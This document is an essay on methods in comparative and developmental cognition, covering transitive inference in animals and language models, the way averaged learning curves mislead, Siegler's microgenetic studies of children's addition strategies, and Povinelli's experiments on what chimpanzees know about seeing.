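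Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, changed the size of the reward. Four macaques learned lists of seven pictures, and in one condition the pictures that came later in the list paid more water. If an animal chose each picture every time it appeared in training, its average payoff would be:

| Picture | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
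|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops of water for a correct choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Average drops per choice in training | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

D is worth twice as much as B on this measure. An animal that chose by these averages would be wrong on 14 of the 21 possible pairs. Simulated learners that used only payoffs never exceeded 60% correct, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys performed well above chance and learned the approximate order, so the payoffs can't explain their success. The payoffs did influence them, since they learned more slowly than when the rewards agreed with the order and tended to misplace A.

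The monkeys seem to have noticed how much water they got, and not only whether they got any, because their choices in the first sessions fitted the amounts better than the order of the list. The pigeon experiment also addresses the objection that the animals ignored reward size, at least for pigeons, because it changed how often choosing D was rewarded and kept the size of each reward the same.

In a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, monkeys and college students first saw only the last two pictures of a seven-picture list, F and G, and learned that F was correct. Then F appeared with pictures they had never seen, all of which ranked above it. On the first such trial, the students chose F about 80% of the time, though they quickly corrected this. The monkeys chose F less than half the time. The monkeys may have relied less on reward than the students did. However, each monkey completed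 between 20 and 76 sessions and each student only one, so the monkeys could have learned that the opening pair always came from the bottom of the list. That generalisation would help them in this experiment, but it is different from working out the order of new pictures.

Some species fail the test, including honeybees. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) removed the problem of unequal choices by holding bees in small tubes and controlling when each smell came with sugar. In three experiments with more than 200 bees, the bees responded equally to B and D, and their responses depended on reward and on which smells they had met most recently. Wasps preferred B to D in an earlier study, but they could move freely, so their choices affected what they experienced. Giurfa and colleagues suggest that limits on memory may explain the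 bees' failure.

Animals of one species may also solve the problem in different ways. Drake University's *relational learning* page describes pigeons with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The damage impaired only the birds that had not been relying on reward values. An average over all the pigeons would have mixed the results of the two strategies.

### An ordering or a chain of steps

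Someone who chooses B over D without relying on reward may be reasoning step by step, from B to C to D, or may be placing the items along a mental line and comparing their positions. The distance between the two items in the list should have opposite effects under these two methods.

Suppose the items on a mental line are one unit apart, and the subject's sense of each position varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose someone working through the links gets each one right 95% of the time, and any slip produces a wrong answer:

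| Distance between the items | Reading off a mental line | Working through the links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% |

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both patterns in the same 40 people. When they had learned an order through practice, they were more accurate on pairs that were far apart. When they had to work out an unfamiliar order from relations shown on the screen, they were slower and less accurate on distant pairs. The same person could therefore make transitive inferences in two ways, depending on how they received the information.

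Most large language models behaved the same way. Russin and colleagues asked them about familiar quantities, such as the populations of countries, and invented facts, such as the relative heights of named people. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar quantities and fell with distance for the invented facts.

Experiments on smaller networks show why performance on the training pairs can't reveal the method. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on neighbouring pairs only. Networks that learned one fixed order during training also judged the distant pairs correctly. Other networks received a new order in every prompt and learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. They did very well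 on neighbouring pairs but showed no transitive inference on pairs like B and D. Networks of this second kind could learn transitive inference when their training included distant pairs, so the failure came from the method they had learned.

A distance effect can appear in a model's confidence even when its accuracy is perfect. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that small transformers were more confident the farther apart two items were, even though they were already answering correctly.

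### Testing GPT-4o like an animal

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate language models should borrow methods from animal research. They recommend designing controls as a hostile critic would, varying the materials, examining the kinds of failure, separating claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and fitting the test to the subject. In one of their examples, chimpanzees learned to match pictures with more than 90% accuracy, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular pictures. In another study, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 items to match but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768.

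Rane and colleagues then tested transitive inference in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The submitted draft of *Position* gives these results:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short questions with a stated relation | 100% |
| Animals listed in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals listed in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Trial and error, with no stated relation | 40% |

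In the last task, GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one and learned whether it was correct. It mastered the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials each. On new pairs, it performed at about chance (50%). Rane and colleagues conclude that it lacked a generalisable ability to make transitive inferences.

The drop from 97% to 78% supports part of this conclusion. If GPT-4o had used only the relations in the prompt, the real sizes of elephants and mice would not have mattered. The 40% is harder to interpret, because that task gives no indication that the words have an order. In rock, paper, scissors, each pair has a winner, but it would be wrong to infer that paper beats scissors because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors. A subject can therefore understand transitivity and have no reason to apply it here. Some people fail in the same way. Jensen and colleagues mention a study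 in which participants who had not realised what the task involved did no better than chance on the critical pairs.

GPT-4o's errors also differed from those of most models in the study by Russin and colleagues. Its accuracy rose with distance even for unfamiliar orders, as if it were reading positions off a line. One model's pattern of errors is therefore a poor guide to how language models in general make these inferences.

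### Signatures and their limits

A *signature* is a pattern of errors, limits or biases that one mechanism would produce and its rivals would not. Siegler's error patterns and the opposite effects of distance are examples. In 2022 Alex Taylor and colleagues used the term *signature testing* for research that looks for such patterns rather than focusing on whether the subject succeeds. In *Animal Minds* (2024), Halina supports the approach because the usual evidence often fits several hypotheses, but argues that researchers should also draw more on neuroscience and biology.

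A small change to a test can make its errors much more informative. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, describe a task in which an experimenter repeatedly hides an object under cup A and then, in full view, hides it under cup B. A subject that searches under A may be unable to suppress its habit, or it may not have been paying attention. Adding a cup C that never hides anything helps to separate these explanations, because habit leads to errors at A, while inattention should lead to errors at A and C alike. This only works if subjects make some mistakes, and great apes make so few that their scores show very little about self-control.

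A *signature limit* is a particular failure that a mechanism should produce even when the subject succeeds on similar tasks. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill used the idea in 2009 to explain how infants might follow other people's beliefs years before they can answer questions about them. They proposed that people have a fast, simple system and a slower, more flexible one. The simple system records where someone last saw an object, which often predicts where that person will look for it. It can't represent *how* someone thinks of the object, so it should fail when a person mistakes one thing for two.

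Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 with a toy that was blue on one side and red on the other. Someone who has seen only one side at a time may think there are two toys. When the task depended only on an object's location, children and adults looked ahead to where the person would reach. When it depended on the mistake about the toy's identity, they did not look to the correct place in advance, even though the adults could work out the right answer if asked. Apperly and Butterfill had predicted exactly this limit.

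The supporting evidence has replicated poorly. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate four well-known experiments that used anticipatory looking to study beliefs. Only one replicated reliably, and its effect disappeared when they removed confounds. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, two of whom had worked on an influential 2007 experiment, repeated it with 160 two-year-olds. Only about half the children looked towards the right place, even when they did not need to consider anyone's beliefs.

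These results especially damage the argument for a signature limit. Failure on the identity task is informative only if the same measure shows success on the location task. If people's eye movements don't reliably anticipate what someone will do in either task, the experiment has detected no ability and so can't show a limit to it. The two-system theory could still be true, but testing it requires a reliable measure.

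### When the test causes the failure

Even a reliable failure may come from the demands of the test. The trap tube requires an animal to use a stick as well as avoid a trap, and *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem (2009)* reports that including a tool greatly affected whether chimpanzees could solve the problem. In another study, great apes could choose whether to push the food or rake it towards them. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee preferred raking, and all three avoided the trap only when it worked, so they passed even the control in which the trap was upside down. However, they failed when they had to push the food.

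Success with the expected pattern of results can also be misleading, because different mechanisms may produce the same pattern. Allen describes a simple neural network, by Carlo De Lillo and colleagues, that corrected its errors after each trial. It chose B over D and did better on pairs that were further apart in the order, although nobody had given it an explicit list or a rule of logic. In an honours thesis on the balance scale, Schapiro built a network that moved from Rule I to Rule II behaviour. The distance effect counts against step-by-step deduction, but it does not show whether the subject has an explicit list or a network of learned connections that acts like one.

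A signature is also little evidence of how far an ability extends. Lazareva explains in Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* that animals which choose B over D often fail at *transitivity*, a similar-sounding task about matching. They learn that a white triangle goes with a red square and that the red square goes with a white cross, but do not then match the triangle with the cross. She thinks researchers need more evidence before they treat the two tasks as tests of one ability.

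In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz advise AI researchers to consider explanations for a model's success that would not occur to them if the subject were human. When a model fails, researchers should vary the conditions to find out why before deciding that it lacks the ability. Their example from animal research is a test in which an experimenter hides food in a container, moves the container out of sight and leaves the food in a new place. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the dogs had been following the container, and other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

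Arithmetic with large numbers is one example for language models. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, so it may read a common number such as 100 as a single token rather than three digits. In a sum such as 100,100,100 + 999,999, the tokens may not line up in a way that helps the model add the numbers. When researchers made models group the digits from right to left, accuracy improved greatly. This is a better defence of the models than von Osten's excuses were of Hans, because the researchers changed the condition they blamed for the errors and the scores went up.

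## What success rates hide and step-by-step analysis shows

Well-chosen problems can separate a general account from a narrow one only if the researcher also looks at each subject's answers. Most published results are averages over many subjects and trials, and an average can show a pattern that no subject followed.

Imagine 100 learners taking a test with two possible answers to each question. Each learner begins by guessing and gets 50% right, then works out the rule and jumps to 90%. One learner jumps at trial 1, another at trial 2, and so on up to trial 100. After t trials, t learners are at 90% and the rest are still at 50%, so the group average is

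(t × 90% + (100 − t) × 50%) / 100 = 50% + 0.4% × t

On a graph, the group's average success rate is a straight line that passes through 60% at trial 25, 70% at trial 50 and 80% at trial 75. Everybody learned in one jump and nobody was ever at 70%, but the line looks like slow, steady learning.

A group whose members all really did improve by 0.4 points per trial would produce the same line. To tell the groups apart, a researcher could stop the training at trial 50 and give everyone ten more questions. Both groups would get seven right on average, but the individual scores would differ:

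| Right out of ten | Learners who jump | Learners who improve steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | about 31 | about 15 |
| 6 to 8 | about 31 | about 70 |
| 9 or 10 | about 37 | about 15 |

By then, half of the learners who jump have the whole rule and the other half have none of it, so "70%" is a poor description of what any of them knows.

The average curve for these learners is 50% plus 40% times the share who have jumped so far. Its shape therefore depends on when people jump and doesn't show how they learn. If everyone who hasn't yet found the rule has a 3% chance of finding it on each trial, about half will have it by trial 23, and the average will rise quickly and then level off like a textbook learning curve. The psychologist William Estes warned in the 1950s that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this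 warning to people learning rules for sorting things into categories, where the average curve usually mixes people who have found the rule with people who haven't.

In 2004 Randy Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual records from several standard learning experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. They concluded that the smooth learning curve came from averaging across animals, because individuals tended to go from untrained to trained behaviour abruptly, often in nearly a single step. A 2022 review, *Slow or sudden*, also concludes that averaging hides how quickly many animals become expert. Krechevsky had already argued in the 1930s for studying "the actual individual as an individual".

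Individual curves need interpretation too. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, studied rats learning when to approach a food tray, and fitted each rat's responses with the kind of curve Gallistel's group had suggested. Often a rat's behaviour didn't change for a while, and then its responses increased fairly gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly from the start, but affects behaviour only once it passes a threshold, fitted each rat's data just as well. Behaviour that appears late or suddenly may therefore come from something that had been growing for some time.

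Researchers can also line up the learners' results by the trial on which each learner began to succeed, then average them. This recovers the jump in the example above, but it can also create a jump where none exists. If success is counted from the start of a learner's first run of ten right answers, the answer just before that run must be wrong, or the run would have started earlier. Even learners who were right 70% of the time throughout would then seem to improve suddenly.

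### One average over several strategies

Averaging is harmless when people use the same method and differ only in speed. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* (Fific, 2014) gives the example of people who search their memory one item at a time. Each person's search time rises in a straight line with the number of items, and so does the average. But if half of a group multiplies by the usual written method and half by drawing sticks and counting where they cross, the average describes a method that nobody uses.

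Something similar happened in research on how children add. To solve 3 + 6, a child can start from the larger number and count up: "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the *min strategy*, because the child counts up by the smaller, or minimum, number. If children always add this way, the time they take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Times for both groups and individual children in Europe and North America fitted this prediction, and for about fifteen years psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by counting up.

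In 1987, Robert Siegler tested the min model by timing children and asking how they had solved each problem. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988) reports that the averaged times again fitted the model. From the times alone, Siegler would have concluded, as others had, that the children consistently used the min strategy. But the children described five different approaches, and most used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

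Siegler then sorted the trials by the strategy the child reported. On trials where children reported counting up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the full data set or in earlier studies. On trials where they reported anything else, it never explained as much as 40%. If the children had been making up their reports, the model's fit would not have differed so much between these groups of trials.

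A strategy used on about a third of trials can make the average times across all trials follow the pattern that strategy would produce alone. An invented example shows how. Remembering an answer takes 2 seconds, counting up from 5 takes 2 seconds plus 1 for each count, and counting from one takes 1 second per count. The children remember easy sums more often and count from one more often on hard sums, as the children in Siegler's study did.

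| Sum | Remember | Count up from 5 | Count from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 1 | 60% of trials | 30% | 10% | 2.7 s |
| 5 + 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.6 s |
| 5 + 3 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 4.7 s |
| 5 + 4 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 6.0 s |

A straight line explains more than 99% of the variation in the last column, with a slope of 1.1 seconds for each extra count. A researcher who saw only those averages would wrongly conclude that the children count up every time.

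Success rates can mislead in the same way. Here a girl does 100 sums in September and another 100 in October:

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 80 sums, 90% right | 40 sums, 95% right |
| Remembering | 20 sums, 60% right | 60 sums, 70% right |
| All sums | 84% right | 80% right |

She improved at both methods, but her total fell because she relied more on memory, which was still less accurate. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. A textbook chapter, *Combining information from multiple participants*, warns that the paradox is not rare and that even mild differences between people or test items can distort combined data.

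A low score may also hide a method that is nearly right. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, shows five subtractions by one boy:

| Problem | Boy's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 307 − 182 | 285 | 125 |
| 856 − 699 | 157 | 157 |
| 606 − 568 | 168 | 38 |
| 308 − 287 | 181 | 21 |
| 835 − 217 | 618 | 618 |

The boy got two out of five subtraction problems right. He made the same two mistakes each time he had to subtract from a zero: he turned that column upside down, so that 0 − 8 became 8 − 0, and he took nothing from the column to its left. The rest of his procedure was sound, though his score suggests a shaky grasp of subtraction. On another test he could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many problems made him subtract from a zero.

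Some children think 2.357 is larger than 2.86 because it has more digits. Others reason that thousandths are smaller than hundredths and always choose the number with fewer digits. If the longer number is larger in half the questions, both groups will score 50%, the same as children who guess.

### Watching a change as it happens

A researcher who wants to know how a child got from one method to another has to be watching at the time. *Microgenetic analysis* is a way of doing this. "Genetic" refers here to the genesis of a skill and has nothing to do with genes. Siegler and Crowley (1991), in *The microgenetic method*, set three requirements:

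1. The researcher observes individual children throughout the period of change, until their behaviour is relatively stable.
2. The observations are frequent compared with the speed of the change.
3. The researcher analyses the observations trial by trial to infer what produced the change.

The second requirement matters most for methods that children use only briefly on the way to a better one. If a child uses such a method for four days, a monthly test has about a 13% chance (4/30) of falling on one of those days. Microgenetic studies range from a single half-hour session to several months. Researchers can apply the same idea to a bee's flight path during one choice, or to copies of an AI model saved at different points in its training.

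The best-known study of this kind followed children as they discovered the min strategy. Siegler and Eric Jenkins published it in 1989 as the book *How Children Discover New Strategies*, but the figures here come from Siegler's 1988 report, written while the study was still running. Siegler and Jenkins tested four- and five-year-olds and chose those who showed no sign of knowing the strategy. They gave each child seven problems a day for about 30 sessions and asked after every problem how the child had solved it. They classified each trial from this explanation and a video of what the child did and said while working, so they could find the exact trial on which the child first counted up from the larger number.

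Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy, some within the first five sessions and others not until the last five. Some realised that they had found something new and that it saved work. Others didn't notice, and a few said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started from the larger number.

Children who discovered the min strategy did not immediately use it wherever it would have helped. At first, children used it on only 15% of the trials on which they counted. Siegler and Jenkins then introduced problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are tedious to count from one but need only two or three counts from the larger number. Within two sessions the share rose to 65%, and it stayed high when ordinary problems such as 7 + 4 returned. Both percentages are averages over children, so the rise includes both first discoveries and wider use by children who already had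 the strategy. Siegler attributed both to the hard problems.

A success rate could easily have hidden all of this, because a child who counts carefully from one and a child who counts on from 7 both get 11 for 7 + 4.

### Why a child might use a good strategy only sometimes

When a child knows a strategy and uses it on only a few problems, it is tempting to say that the child has a narrow rule. But Siegler points out that young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than to count from one. They are slower and make more mistakes per count. If each count up from the larger number costs as much effort as 2.5 counts from one (an invented figure), the comparison looks like this:

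| Problem | Effort, counting from one | Effort, counting up from the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 + 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 7 + 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 + 23 | 25 | 5 |

A child who fully understood both counting from one and the min strategy (counting up from the larger number) would still have reason to count from one on 5 + 5, and little reason to switch on 7 + 4. Kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. A child with a general method may therefore sensibly use it only on some problems, so the researcher has to compare the effort each method takes before treating selective use as evidence of a narrow method.

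Siegler built a computer model of how such choices could arise. It records how fast and accurate each strategy has been, both on each problem and overall, and is more likely to choose strategies with better records. For a new problem, it uses only the overall record. This is one way that success with 2 + 23 could make a child more likely to count up on 7 + 4. A new strategy has no record, so the model gives it temporary "novelty points" that raise its chance of being chosen.

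The model also learns to remember answers. Each time it produces an answer, right or wrong, it strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. The multiplication version got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten tries but was right 99% of the time by the end, because adding eights or nines produced 72 more often than any other number. Later mistakes can still reflect the old method. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36. They make the same types of error later, when answering from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

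This model could choose among strategies but not invent any. A later model, described in Shrager and Siegler's *SCADS* (1998), could invent them. It discovered the same addition strategies as children, in the same order, without first failing. It also used a new strategy narrowly at first and more widely after hard problems. Randolph Jones and Kurt VanLehn likewise found that their model of the change from counting everything to counting up sometimes had to learn without first getting stuck. These simulations show that fairly simple processes can produce what children do, but not that children's minds use the same processes. The simulations also don't require a child to understand why both methods give the same total.

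### Overlapping waves and the question of having a concept

Siegler (2009), in *Microgenetic studies of self-explanation*, proposes that children's strategies develop in *overlapping waves*. A child has several strategies at any time and, with development, changes how often he or she uses each one. Psychologists have often described development instead as a staircase, on which a child moves up to a better method and leaves the old one behind. Early in first grade, the same child, given the same sum, may count from one on one occasion, count up from the larger number on another and remember the answer on a third. Children also keep using slow, inaccurate methods for years after they have mastered better ones.

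In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found nine strategies in each of the third and fifth grades. Individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did, so having several methods is not a sign of immaturity.

It is harder to tell from a short test whether a child has a concept when the child switches between methods. If a boy uses a method on 30% of problems, a tester who gives him one problem has a 30% chance of seeing it, and a tester who gives him five has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once. The two testers may well disagree about what he can do, although he hasn't changed. Similarly, if a child steadily uses one method 60% of the time and another 40%, a one-problem test repeated months later will show a different method in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In half of those cases the child will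 seem to have advanced, and in the other half to have slipped back.

Asking which methods a child has, how often the child uses each, and on which problems is more informative. But overlapping waves describe methods, and a single concept can lie behind several methods. A child who understands that 2 + 23 and 23 + 2 have the same total could still add in five different ways. Another child might start from the larger number only because it is quicker. Finding out whether that child understands why this works requires a separate test, such as asking whether a puppet that adds this way is cheating.

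Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a method that appears only after practice. Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (1995), in *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that if people improve after a few sessions without teaching, the improved performance was within their capabilities and is part of their competence. On this view, a single test underestimates them. This seems right if practice only made them comfortable with the task. But if they worked out something new in the third session, they were able to learn it on the first day but didn't yet know it.

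### Objections to the method

Microgenetic studies depend heavily on what people say about their own thinking, and Siegler and Jenkins's recordings show that children sometimes get it wrong. The video catches mistakes that can be seen or heard, and solution times provide another check, but neither helps much when a child sits still, says "I just knew it" and takes four seconds. The 86% and 40% figures show that children's reports are accurate enough to sort trials into useful groups, but not that every report is true.

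Children's gestures can convey information that their words leave out. Bruce Bower's article *Learning in Waves* describes how Martha Alibali and her colleagues gave third and fourth graders problems like 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. A child might say that he had added all four numbers and got 16, while pointing only at the 3 and the 5, the two numbers he needed to add. Children whose gestures and words briefly disagreed learned more from later teaching than children whose gestures always matched their words. A researcher who relied on speech alone would have classified both groups as wrong.

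A more serious objection is that the testing may cause the change. Few four-year-olds do seven sums a day for a month, with an adult asking after each one how they did it. Siegler himself reports that children learn more when they explain why right answers are right and wrong ones wrong, so asking "How did you do that?" might teach them. A comparison group that did the same problems without those questions would show how much the questions contribute. Repetition can also have the opposite effect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that it can bore children and reduce their motivation, and a bored child may return to an old method for reasons unrelated to understanding.

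Defenders of the method reply that it is meant to speed up change. Deanna Kuhn and colleagues gave people no instruction or feedback on their strategies, and reasoned that extra practice would make a natural change happen faster without altering its character. But in *Microgenetic Study of Change* (1995), Kuhn listed questions that researchers still had to answer before anyone could take these studies as a guide to natural development. They needed to find out whether people can change this way only at certain stages of development, whether the change extends across subject matter, and why it happens at all.

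Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* concludes more confidently that changes in these studies appear comparable to those in long-term studies and differ mainly in how long they take. One way to check is to compare the order in which strategies appear over weeks of practice with the order in which they appear as children get older. A match would support the method, but two groups could pass through the same stages for different reasons. Practice might lead one group to the min strategy, while the other starts using it because children can hold more in mind at six than at four.

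Samples are usually small because the work is slow. *The application of the microgenetic method to studies of learning in science* found about thirty such studies in science education, most of them with few participants. One followed a single four-year-old who was learning about air pressure. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, seven of nine children discovered the strategy, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 94%. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many children would discover the strategy under the same conditions. It is much better evidence that children *can* discover it without noticing, or can discover it and then rarely use it, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that these things happen.

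The same review raises a problem that more data only partly solves. If a pupil explains air pressure one way on Monday and another way on Thursday, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had both ideas all along. The review suggests choosing a period short enough to assume that no real change took place, and treating all variation within it as a mixture of existing ideas. If a later mixture clearly differs from the earlier one, that is evidence of change. The result depends on the assumption of no change within the period, which could be wrong if a child discovers something during a session.

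### What the record shows about breadth

A trial-by-trial record shows the order in which a child learns rules. Children who move from counting everything to counting up typically pass through intermediate methods, such as counting straight through from one without first counting each number. A researcher who tests only before and after may mistake a series of small changes, each easy to make from the last, for one big insight.

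The record can also show how widely each new rule applies. Alibali's group taught children to solve equations like the one with the 3 and the 5, then gave them new equations that involved multiplication. The children who did best had tried several strategies and changed gradually. Those who had switched abruptly did much worse. Alibali suggests that gradual change may produce more flexible knowledge. However, most of the children who switched abruptly had been using only one or two strategies and were then told to add the two numbers that appear on only one side. This narrow procedure may have caused both the sudden improvement and the poor transfer, in which case the speed of the change did not matter.

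Old strategies may also keep children from using a new one more widely. In *Explanation and Generalization in Young Children's Strategy Learning*, Crowley and Siegler found that explanations helped children extend a new strategy by giving them new goals, which kept them using it when familiar strategies might have interfered. Explanations helped equally whether children came up with them or heard them from the experimenter. A child who fails to use a rule in a new context may therefore know that it applies there but fall back on an old habit.

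Researchers have to follow the same person in more than one context to see whether performance in them improves together. Kuhn and colleagues did this for ten weeks with preadolescents and adults at a community college. Each person had two sessions a week, one on a physical problem, such as which features of a toy boat affect its speed, and one on a social problem, such as why some pupils do badly at school. People chose which cases to examine and drew conclusions from them. Some of their strategies were valid, such as changing one feature at a time, and others were not. At the start of the sixth week, Kuhn and colleagues replaced both problems with new ones.

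Both age groups kept their progress when the problems changed. They should have slipped back if they had been learning separate rules about boats and about pupils. New strategies also appeared at about the same time in physical and social problems, although people did worse on the social ones throughout. This is good evidence that what they learned was broader than any one subject. It is less clear how much broader, because every problem required people to examine some cases and decide which features matter. Someone could learn to do that well without thinking to do it elsewhere, such as when reading a newspaper.

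Almost everyone in the study, adults included, mixed valid and invalid strategies throughout. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this affects any comparison between contexts. Suppose a woman uses a valid strategy half the time, whatever the subject. If a researcher tests her once on boats and once on pupils, the results will differ half the time, making her ability seem to depend on the subject. Two tests on boats would differ just as often. Before concluding that someone has a narrow capacity, a researcher needs to know how much that person varies when the context stays the same.

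Relapses can be informative too. Siegler and Zhe Chen gave toddlers a choice of six tools for getting a toy from the middle of a table. Only one was both long enough and the right shape to pull the toy in. After a demonstration or a hint, and then a second set of tools, the children faced a third set without help. The two-and-a-half-year-olds who had received instruction usually chose the right tool straight away, even though it was new. The one-and-a-half-year-olds also improved, especially after a demonstration, but often went back to earlier tactics such as appealing to their mothers. A success rate alone would not show whether the children who failed had chosen the wrong tool or stopped using tools, and only choosing the wrong tool suggests that they didn't know what makes a tool work.

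Another study followed infants going up and down ramps. With practice, crawlers learned to make safer choices. When the same infants began to walk, they went back to heading straight down steep slopes and had to learn all over again. A general idea that steep slopes are dangerous should have carried over from crawling to walking. The infants seem to have learned which slopes they could manage on hands and knees, although walking may also have taken so much of their attention that they couldn't use what they knew.

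## Rules learned one after another: chimpanzees and seeing

Infants who had learned as crawlers to avoid steep slopes had to learn it again as walkers. Chimpanzees also seem to have learned one situation at a time in experiments where they chose between two people, only one of whom could see them. They eventually did so well that someone who looked only at their final scores might have said they understood seeing. Daniel Povinelli, the psychologist who led the work, thinks they had learned a few rules about bodies and faces. Other researchers had chimpanzees compete with each other for food, and concluded that chimpanzees do know what others can see.

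### Begging from one of two people

Povinelli and Eddy (1996), in *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, reported 15 studies with six or seven young chimpanzees and with preschool children. Povinelli (2001), in *The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes*, describes these experiments and the ones that followed. Chimpanzees beg by reaching out with the palm up. The apes first learned to do this through a hole in a clear plastic panel, in front of a familiar person who then handed them food. On test trials, two people waited behind the panel, but only one could see the ape. Several of the people's poses copied games the apes liked to play, such as putting buckets on their heads and walking around until they bumped into something.

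The apes' choices depended on what kept the other person from seeing, and on how much practice they had had:

| What kept one person from seeing | First tests | After more practice |
|---|---|---|
| Facing away | Right from the first trial | Right |
| A bucket over her head | Chance | Right |
| Hands over her eyes | Chance | Right |
| A screen in front of her face | Chance | Right |
| Facing away, while the other person, also facing away, looked over her shoulder | Chance | Right |
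| Closed eyes | Chance | Right |
| A blindfold over her eyes, while the other person wore one over her mouth | Chance | Chance |

The apes were paying attention. They paused when they found two people waiting, and they chose the right hole 98% of the time when only one person was there.

The chimpanzees may have succeeded immediately when one person faced away because that is the most natural case of not seeing. But in training they had always begged from someone who faced them, so they may just have learned to look for the front of a body. To test this, Povinelli's group had both people face away while one looked back over her shoulder, a pose that chimpanzees see every day. An ape that understood seeing should have found this easy, but the apes chose at random.

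The apes began to succeed with screens only after several more experiments. Once they did, they also chose the person looking over her shoulder, so they had learned more than a fact about screens. They may have realised that the task was about seeing, or they may have learned to beg from whoever's face was visible. Blindfolds separate these explanations, because a blindfold over the eyes leaves as much of the face in view as one over the mouth. The apes now did well with buckets and hands but still chose at random with blindfolds. They also chose at random when one person looked at them and the other stared at the ceiling, even though they turned to see what she was staring at.

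Later they learned to prefer open eyes to closed ones. When the researchers set a visible face against visible eyes, the apes went by the face. Povinelli describes what they had learned as three rules, in order of priority:

1. Beg from the person whose front is towards you.
2. If that doesn't settle it, beg from the person whose face you can see.
3. If that doesn't settle it either, beg from the person whose eyes you can see.

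Each of these rules is a context-specific generalisation. The face rule works for buckets, screens and turned heads, including cases the apes had not practised, but not for blindfolds.

Povinelli's group gave children aged two to four some of the same choices, with stickers in place of food. Even among the youngest, most chose correctly from the first trial in most or all conditions. The task can therefore detect an understanding of seeing, at least in subjects who are used to adults helping them.

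### A high score from three rules

Thirteen months later, the apes again performed at chance on conditions they had learned well, and they needed 48 trials with the screens before they began to improve. Povinelli thinks children would not forget so completely. But nobody brought the children back a year later to check, and children get daily practice at working out who can see them.

James Reaux, Laura Theall and Povinelli published a more revealing test in 1999, when the apes had been tested again at age eight or nine. The apes again started at chance, and relearned many of the conditions within about 16 trials. The researchers then combined two conditions that several apes had mastered. One person faced the ape with her eyes closed, and the other faced away but looked over her shoulder with her eyes open. An ape that follows the rules will beg from the person who can't see, because the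 first rule concerns the front of the body. The apes did this on every trial, while continuing to do well on the two original conditions.

An overall success rate could easily hide this. Suppose an ape follows the three rules perfectly and gets ten trials of each of the six conditions the apes mastered, plus ten of the mixed one. It will get 60 out of 70 right, or 86%, and look like an ape that understands seeing and is occasionally careless. But all ten mistakes come from the one condition where the rules and an understanding of seeing lead to different choices.

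Those mistakes are better evidence than the early failures were. A bored or confused ape would choose at random, so choosing the wrong person every time must have another cause. Povinelli's group had also predicted that apes relying on faces would fail with blindfolds and with the person staring at the ceiling, so they did not invent the face rule to fit those results.

It is less clear that the apes had no idea of seeing at all. People who faced them had been giving them food for years, and a strong habit can override something an animal knows. The early sessions also gave them little reason to think hard, because only two trials in ten offered a choice between people. An ape that guessed on those two would still get food about nine times out of ten. Povinelli and Eddy had left open whether older chimpanzees would do better, or whether chimpanzees might understand attention without tying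 it to the eyes. The 1999 tests make the first possibility less likely but don't address the second.

Povinelli's apes also did something that seems to require more than the three rules. When a person leaned over and looked at their own side of a partition, which the ape couldn't see, the ape went round to look there too. If it had followed the line of the person's gaze straight through the partition, it would have turned and searched the wall behind itself. Povinelli suggests that chimpanzees learn from experience that the space behind a barrier doesn't matter when they follow someone's gaze, but he had not tested this.

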